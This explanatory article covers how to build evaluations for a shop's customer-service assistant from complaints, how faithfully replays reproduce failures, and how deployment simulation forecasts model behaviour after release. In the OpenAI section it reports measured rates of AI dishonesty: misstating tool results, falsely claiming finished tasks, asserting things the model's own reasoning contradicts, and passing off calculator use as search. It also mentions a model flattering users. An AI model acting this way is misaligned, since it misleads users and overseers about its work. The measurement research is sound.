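A replay of a complaint is a fair test if the shop's assistant receives the same orders, help pages and earlier messages as it did originally, even if its new answer is worded differently. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that reproducing the printed text, the database changes and a checker's verdict are different requirements. The paper compares two methods of rebuilding failed runs in a test environment of simulated apps. One method looked much worse than the other in a strict comparison of text, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared the final databases and verdicts.

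### Looking for similar test cases

The last step is to search the 200 test cases for ones similar to each complaint. A similar case has to share both the topic and the condition that caused the failure. If the assistant gave the wrong return deadline because a customer mentioned halfway through the conversation that the item was a gift, a test case about ordinary returns isn't similar enough.

To find that condition, the team can shorten the conversation. hamel.dev gives the example of a shopping assistant that states the wrong returns policy in its fourth reply. If it makes the same mistake when someone asks only for the product's return period, the earlier messages didn't cause the error, and a one-line test case is enough.

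### What each result suggests

| What the shop finds | What to suspect | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The grader fails the original answer, but the eval passed | The cases, their weights or the average | Whether the test set has similar cases, and whether they failed |
| The grader passes the original answer | The metric or the pass mark | Whether any metric covers the fault, and how low the answer scored |
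| The stored text is fine | The service around the model | The displayed reply, the wait and any changes to the order |
| New answers keep failing | A fault that still affects customers | What the search and tools supplied |
| New answers succeed | Chance, a fix since the complaint, or an unfaithful reconstruction | How the old version answers the same prefix |

If the shop can still run the old version of the assistant, comparing it with the current version helps to separate the three explanations in the last row. Suppose the old version fails 8 of 20 regenerations and the current version fails none. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, so a change since the complaint has probably fixed the fault or made it much rarer. If the old version fails only 2 of 20, the current version's lack of failures could easily be luck, and the team needs more regenerations.

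If the old version never fails, the replay may have left something out, such as facts stored about the customer or a faulty server that handled the original request. The team can compare the replay's retrieved pages and tool results with the recorded ones. If they match, the customer may have received a rare bad answer, which still matters when 10,000 customers a week use the assistant.

### Sixty complaints

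Suppose the shop randomly samples 60 complaints that seemed, on a first reading, to describe a failure by the assistant. Staff check the records and confirm 48 of them. The team then rescores the answers behind those 48 complaints, along with 60 controls, using the original eval, which measures only faithfulness and has a pass mark of 0.7.

| Result for the 48 confirmed failures | Number |
|---|---:|
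| The grader caught the failure | 15 |
| The fault concerned a property that the eval doesn't grade | 14 |
| The answer scored low, but above the pass mark | 6 |
| The failure happened outside the text | 13 |

The catch rate is 15/48, or 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 45%. The sample is small, but even at the top of that range, the grader misses more than half of these failures.

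It also wrongly flagged 6 of the 60 controls (10%). The grader is better than guessing, but its flags would be hard to use on live traffic. If 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly conversations failed and both rates held, it would flag about 310 bad conversations and 900 good ones.

The grader could not catch the 13 failures outside the text because it never received the evidence. It caught 15 of the other 35, or 43%, close to the 40% of bad answers it caught in the earlier labeling exercise. The shop learned from the complaints that any grader that reads only the model's text would miss more than a quarter of the confirmed failures.

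### What to change for each group

For the 15 failures that the grader caught, the shop should examine the test set, not the grader. Suppose nine have no similar test case, four belong to request types that the test set underweights, and two resemble test cases that already failed without pulling the average below 90%. The shop can add cases for the nine, correct the weights for the four, and report separate pass rates for the request types of the last two.

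Anthropic recommends drawing new cases from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that harm users most. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start. Each should come with a reference answer that passes every grader, which proves that the case is solvable and the graders work. If a strong model fails a case on every one of many attempts, the case is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where one grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed such errors and used a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score rose to 95%.

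New cases should also cover the opposite mistake. When Anthropic built evals for Claude's web search, it included both questions that needed a search and questions Claude could answer from memory. Testing only the first kind could have encouraged Claude to search for almost everything. If the shop adds five conversations in which the assistant wrongly refused a refund, it should also add some in which refusing is right.

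The 14 failures in ungraded properties need new metrics. In an OpenAI example about an apartment rental assistant, the team groups and counts the observed failures before building any graders, so it knows which problems are most common. hamel.dev recommends a separate LLM judge for each type of failure, with 100 to 200 labeled examples to develop and check it. Some failures don't justify that work. If the assistant omits return postage because its instructions don't mention it, the developers should first add it to the instructions and see whether the problem persists.

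With enough feedback, a team can derive its evaluation criteria from what users wrote. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues did this in *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) for software that writes notes on medical visits, using clinicians' ratings and comments on over 21,000 visits. A language model read the comments in batches and proposed yes-or-no questions about the notes. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped questions that didn't apply to every visit.

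They then tested whether an LLM judge could apply each question. They took ten notes that satisfied the question, had each rewritten to violate it, and generally kept the question only if the judge marked at least 70% of the rewritten notes as failing. The shop could do the same with little effort by taking ten good replies about returns, deleting the rule on sale items from each, and counting how many the judge then fails.

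The final checklist had 25 questions, and the researchers compared it with a ten-question checklist that a model had written without the feedback. Notes that experts preferred scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist but not on the other. The feedback checklist also detected repeated sentences and scrambled text, which the other missed. Its greater length may explain some of this advantage. Both checklists touched on about 98% of the comments, so the feedback seems to have improved the questions more than it added new subjects.

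A stricter pass mark might catch the six answers that scored low but passed. Suppose that raising it to 0.9 would catch all six but increase false alarms among the 60 controls from 6 to 13. If staff find that five of the six answers contained an invented deadline or price, a better change is to fail any answer with an unsupported deadline or price, whatever its overall score.

Suppose that, of the 13 failures outside the text, seven were replies that the app cut off, four were replies that took more than a minute, and two were refunds where the tool paid the wrong amount. The shop should give the grader the displayed reply, the response time and the order records, and add end-to-end tests for these faults.

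Chawla and Koul's software suits the two wrong refunds. In one of their six test incidents, an agent requested a refund equal to the order number. Their test replays the model's recorded request and runs the new refund tool on it, so it passes only if the tool refuses. For all six incidents, such tests failed the faulty code and passed the corrected code. A test that replayed everything from the record failed both versions, because it kept returning the old refund. The incidents were small and the models were simulated, so the result shows that the method works but not how many real faults it would find.

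### Holding back complaints from the repair

The repaired eval will do well on the 48 failures used to repair it. To find out whether it catches others, the shop should set aside a second random sample of complaints and controls before anyone reads the first. If staff later confirm 50 failures in the second sample, the shop can count how many of them the eval catches.

| | Original eval | Repaired eval |
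|---|---:|---:|
| Failures used for the repair | 15 of 48 (31%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Failures held back | 16 of 50 (32%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| False alarms among held-back controls | 6 of 60 (10%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

The figure to report is 62%, with an interval of about 48% to 74%. The repair nearly doubled the catch rate on new complaints, but it also caused a few more false alarms. The 85% figure is too high because staff wrote some of the new rules while looking at the conversations used to calculate it.

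Suppose three of the original complaints came from customers who didn't know that free returns exclude sale items. Staff might tell the judge to fail any answer about returns that doesn't mention sale items. The judge would catch all three, but also fail good answers to customers who had bought nothing in a sale. The controls would reveal that mistake, but not that the rule is too narrow to catch the next omission, which might concern gift cards.

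Chawla and Koul's experiment shows how little tests based on one incident cover. They made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as altering a comparison in the code, and their tests detected 51. None of the 141 missed changes would have let the recorded mistake happen again, and 110 of them were impossible to detect from those recordings because they made a difference only with other inputs. After adding a complaint to its tests, the shop should write a few variants of it with different amounts, products and wording.

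hamel.dev recommends using the final set of labeled examples only once, after all changes to a judge are finished. If the developers read the held-back failures and adjust the eval again, they need fresh complaints for the next test. Complaints from later weeks are especially useful because they include problems that didn't exist when the team made the repair.

The shop should also keep complaint cases separate from its representative questions. If it added the 48 failures to the original 200 questions and the assistant passed 20 of the 48, the pass rate would drop from 94% to 84% even though the service hadn't changed. Kept separate, the complaint cases can show whether old faults return. Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on tests of this kind. Staff should keep reading some random conversations, because users don't complain about every failure.

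### Why the results often change nothing

Some companies already build evals from users' problems. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a replayable eval that the video-editing company Descript built from real user projects. It measures quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change, and signs of user dissatisfaction now guide its development. AI Engineer (2025) reports that Zapier, which makes office automation software, turns failures and unfamiliar uses into evals and product changes.

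OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends a similar routine. Teams log inputs, outputs and outcomes, send ambiguous or costly cases to experts, and add the experts' judgments to the eval. The experts should also audit any LLM grader regularly. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* advises developers to log everything so they can search the logs for test cases. It also lists using test sets that don't reflect production traffic as a common mistake.

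None of this guarantees that a team will act on what it finds. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* in early 2025, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. They did collect plenty of evidence, though. Twelve began with informal product trials they called "vibe checks", and 15 worked with subject experts.

Often teams couldn't tell from the evidence what to change. One team learned that a young Black woman found its chatbot patronizing. The team accepted this, but the cause could have been the instructions about tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of its questions. Low scores were also hard to trace. They might come from the model, its instructions, the search or a combination, and one practitioner described having to develop a separate set of tests to find the cause.

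Other teams had never decided what they would do about a bad result. One practitioner asked what would happen if the score for groundedness, which is close to faithfulness, came back at 0.5. The best answer was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would stop the product. When problems emerged late in development, some teams released the product anyway and never returned to the problems.

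The study relied on self-reports from people recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so its figures may not represent the industry. But the difficulty was similar in small startups and large companies, which suggests that more money alone wouldn't remove it.

The researchers propose three remedies based on what the more successful teams did. For each component, a team should write down the most likely failure, how it would detect that failure and what it could adjust. It should also keep a shared log of what it observes and decides, and change one thing at a time, measuring the effect before making the next change.

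The shop could apply this to its 14 failures in ungraded properties. Before replaying them, it could agree that the developers will choose whether to change the search or the instructions based on what the search retrieved, as in the broken parcel example. They could start by changing only the search, then regenerate ten answers to each of the 14 prefixes and record how many now give the customer what was missing. If they also changed the instructions and the model, they couldn't tell from a better result which change to keep.

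## Does replay predict what users will meet after release?

Replaying complaint conversations shows whether an eval detects failures that have already happened. It can't show how often a new version of the assistant will fail, because the old version failed in all of those conversations. To estimate that, the shop needs a random sample of all its conversations.

Suppose the old version of an assistant fails in 600 of 10,000 weekly conversations. A new version gives good answers in half of those 600, but fails in 5% of the 9,400 that the old version handled well. The failure rate on the old failures drops from 100% to 50%, but the new version fails in 300 + 470 = 770 conversations, so the overall rate rises from 6% to 7.7%. Even an unchanged assistant would seem to improve on the old failures, since some of them happened by chance and won't recur.

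If the shop instead regenerates answers to 1,000 randomly chosen conversation prefixes and 77 fail, its estimated failure rate is 7.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 9.5%. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the grader and on how closely the replay matches real use. OpenAI has tested how well such estimates predict failure rates after release.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

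In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in five steps.

1. Draw conversation prefixes at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
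3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misconduct that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of behaviors to track.
4. Count each behavior with an LLM judge whose instructions are then frozen. The share of replies that show the behavior is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviors. Some involved harmful content, such as harassment, and the others were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

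The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed its main forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", which come from production conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times.

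Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so the test couldn't detect a change, although the live rate rose or fell at every release. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, so the simulation did better only on large changes.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows four forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

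| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast was a clear success, because it predicted that a common form of dishonesty would triple. The last, for what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the behavior would almost disappear, but the behavior tripled.

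Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old live rate was already a good forecast for them. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A team doesn't know which group a behavior belongs to until after the release. It could treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate, and otherwise expect roughly the current rate.

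After seeing the live results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. Both corrections made the simulation look less impressive, and the paper reports the corrected results.

The simulation did better at finding a new problem. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was tracking it, and the automatic search of simulated replies would have found it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so we can't tell from this one case how many rarer problems the search would miss.

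### Old conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the test environment doesn't run the model as the live product does. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own live conversations. The prefixes were then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the live rate came from the environment. The error in the original forecast is the product of two ratios:

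forecast / live rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / live rate)

Suppose the shop's replay forecasts a failure rate of 4%, but the live rate is 10%. Replaying the new version's own conversations gives a rate of 5%. The old prefixes lowered the forecast by a factor of 1.25 (5/4), and the environment lowered it by a factor of 2 (10/5).

In OpenAI's case, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. The old prefixes probably mattered less because people asked successive versions of the same product for similar things. Old prefixes would matter more if the shop launched a subscription service, since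 no earlier conversation would mention it.

Conversations also change over time. For a typical behavior, the live rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but the variation still suggests that a team should replay its most recent conversations.

The shop can check its environment before it has a new version to test. It regenerates the current assistant's answers to last week's conversations and applies the same grader to the new answers and the originals. If 6% of the originals fail but only 3% of the new answers do, the replay probably leaves out something that causes failures, such as the app's length limit.

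### Tools, next messages and missing conversations

A recorded conversation contains results only for the tool calls that the old assistant made. If the new assistant looks up a different order, the recording contains no result for that lookup. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tool results. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of each session and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. But an invented result can be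 convincing and still be wrong. The shop would do better to run lookups on a copy of its order database, as it does when replaying complaints.

As with complaints, the replay has to stop after one reply, because the customer's recorded next message was a response to the old assistant. The replay therefore can't show whether the customer eventually gets a refund. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls this kind of test static evaluation.

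The earlier replies in a prefix also come from the old assistant. If one of them gave the wrong return deadline, the new assistant has to deal with a mistake it might never have made. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations in which a model must call tools, warns that correct earlier turns can instead act as examples and inflate a model's score on later ones.

A simulated user could continue the conversation, but simulated users tend to be easier to serve than real ones. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating more than one reply.

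Privacy limits which conversations a team can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information automatically. It also left out business accounts, temporary chats, requests through the API, the coding agent Codex and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file, so its forecasts cover only the remaining traffic. If the shop left out conversations with attachments, it would miss many complaints about broken parcels, because those customers often send a photo.

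Some failures are too rare to measure with a random sample. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The shop still needs its stress set for these failures. OpenAI also still uses challenging requests from production, for example to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use a company's private conversations, and a new product doesn't have any yet. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations from WildChat could be used instead. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, then compared the results with rates from live use.

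The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful. Williams and colleagues report the same experiment for three of the models, with an average error of 2.44 times using WildChat and 1.75 times using OpenAI's own recent conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. When WildChat conversations were replayed, GPT-5.1 used the browser as a calculator about as often as it did in live use, so conversations from years earlier can reveal a model's new fault.

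Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviors most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, as for the other behaviors. They also report an average error of only 3.6 times for a group of eight behaviors that includes these six, so a few extreme misses probably account for much of the difference. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The shop would learn more from a few hundred of its own conversations, in which customers ask about real orders.

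### Does replay predict ordinary quality?

OpenAI's judges looked for misconduct and disallowed content. OpenAI says that the method could be applied to "any deployment-time model property", but its study didn't test whether replay predicts complaints about incomplete, curt or slow answers. It is reasonable to expect replay to predict complaints about completeness and tone if the judge is reliable, because these faults are visible in the text. The shop also needs a far smaller sample than OpenAI, because its assistant fails in 6% of conversations, while the most frequent behavior in the GPT-5.4 study occurred in about 0.3% of replies. Replay predicts delay poorly, because test servers don't have the same load as live ones on a busy evening.

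The closest study of ordinary use is Meta's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cut production conversations off at a user message and had different versions of an assistant write the next reply. A trained classifier then estimated how likely the user was to come back within six hours. The researchers combined these estimates with other information about each version to predict changes in engagement, then compared their predictions with later A/B tests.

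After fixing the method, the researchers tested it on 113 comparisons from eight new A/B tests. It predicted a change in 75 of them, and 58 of those predictions were correct. The other 17 comparisons showed no significant change, and none went in the opposite direction. But much of this success came from knowing whether the new model belonged to a more or less capable class than the old one, which has nothing to do with replay. When the classes differed, the classifier's score alone gave the wrong direction in 31 of 35 comparisons.

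The 78 comparisons between models of the same class are more relevant to a shop that is changing its assistant's instructions. In these comparisons, the method predicted 42 changes and missed eight others. A/B tests confirmed 25 of the 42. The predictions are useful for deciding which versions to test first, but too unreliable for choosing which one to release. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that engagement is a poor measure of service.

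In the same study, 100 cases chosen because a strong and a weak assistant would probably reply differently predicted the A/B results about twice as well as 100 cases chosen at random. The advantage shrank as the sample grew. The shop could use a small set of such cases to compare two versions, but it couldn't treat the failure rate on them as the rate customers will experience, because the cases are unrepresentative.

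Results elsewhere vary widely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a model to predict how likely users were to give each reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of an assistant, the model's average prediction on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in A/B tests. The paper warns that not all user signals are so predictable, and users can like a model because it flatters them, as happened with GPT-4o. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between offline scores and live results at the bank Nubank, but it used both real and simulated conversations, so the result isn't specifically about replay.

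Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, had less success with a tool that suggests edits as programmers type. They replayed recorded editing sessions and compared several offline scores with the results of 20 A/B tests. None of the correlations they present was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of correlations they had tested. Each used at most ten experiments, so the study may have been too small to confirm a real relationship.

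### Releasing to a few users first

In a gradual rollout, the team gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and increases the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. If the team chooses those users at random and compares them with the others, the early steps also serve as an A/B test. Unlike replay, a rollout includes the live servers, the app and the customer's reaction. The shop can see whether people rephrase their question, phone the staff or get their refund.

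The disadvantage of testing on live traffic is that real customers receive the bad answers. Suppose a new version raises the failure rate from 6% to 9%. To have a good chance of detecting this, staff would need to grade about 1,200 conversations with each version. If 5% of customers get the new version, that takes about two and a half weeks, and about 36 more customers than usual get a bad answer. If everyone gets it and the shop takes a week to notice, the increase is 300 customers. Replaying the same prefixes with both versions might detect the difference with about 430 cases and no harm to customers, if the replay is faithful.

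The Copilot team first replayed recorded sessions, then gave promising versions to a small random share of users, usually for one or two weeks. It stopped four of 24 such live tests early, mostly because the new version was clearly worse. The live tests also showed that users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped repeating ones they had ignored, although the model was the same. Replaying only the model's output would have missed this improvement.

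Live tests also miss problems. One version of the Copilot model put correct code a few lines away from where it belonged, and neither the offline benchmarks nor the online experiments caught it. Staff noticed it while using the tool. The team then added such cases to a set of 19 that they tested every new version on before further testing.

The shop could first replay a random sample, reject versions that do clearly worse, and give the best remaining one to 5% of customers. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar sequence for customer-service agents, in which a new version must pass two offline stages before the team compares it with the current version online. Before each rollout, the shop should write down the failure rate it expects. Afterwards, it can apply the same grader to live answers and see how far off the forecast was.

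With enough of these records, a team might be able to release some changes without an A/B test. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, sets out what it would need to know:

P(τ ≤ 0 | X = x)

Here x is the improvement the team measured offline, and τ is the true effect on users. The expression gives the probability that a change with that offline improvement fails to help users or harms them. The team has to estimate this probability from earlier changes of the same kind, for which it measured both the offline and the live effect. It can't get the probability from evidence that a judge agrees with people about individual answers.

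In Schultzberg's worked example of a support agent, offline improvements explain 60% of the variation in live effects, which is a fairly strong relationship. To keep the risk of a useless or harmful release below 10%, the team would need an offline improvement of at least 2.94 percentage points. It could release 14% of changes and drop 6% on offline evidence alone, but would still need to A/B test the remaining 80%.

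In data from 183 real headline experiments, an LLM judge's clarity ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, so under the same rule, every change went to an A/B test. This was a hard case because clear headlines don't necessarily attract clicks.

A team that skips A/B tests also stops learning whether its offline scores still predict what happens to users. Schultzberg therefore recommends testing a random share of the changes that the rule would have released anyway. If the shop's customers started sending more photos, for example, a text-only replay could become less accurate without any change in its scores, and these tests could reveal this.
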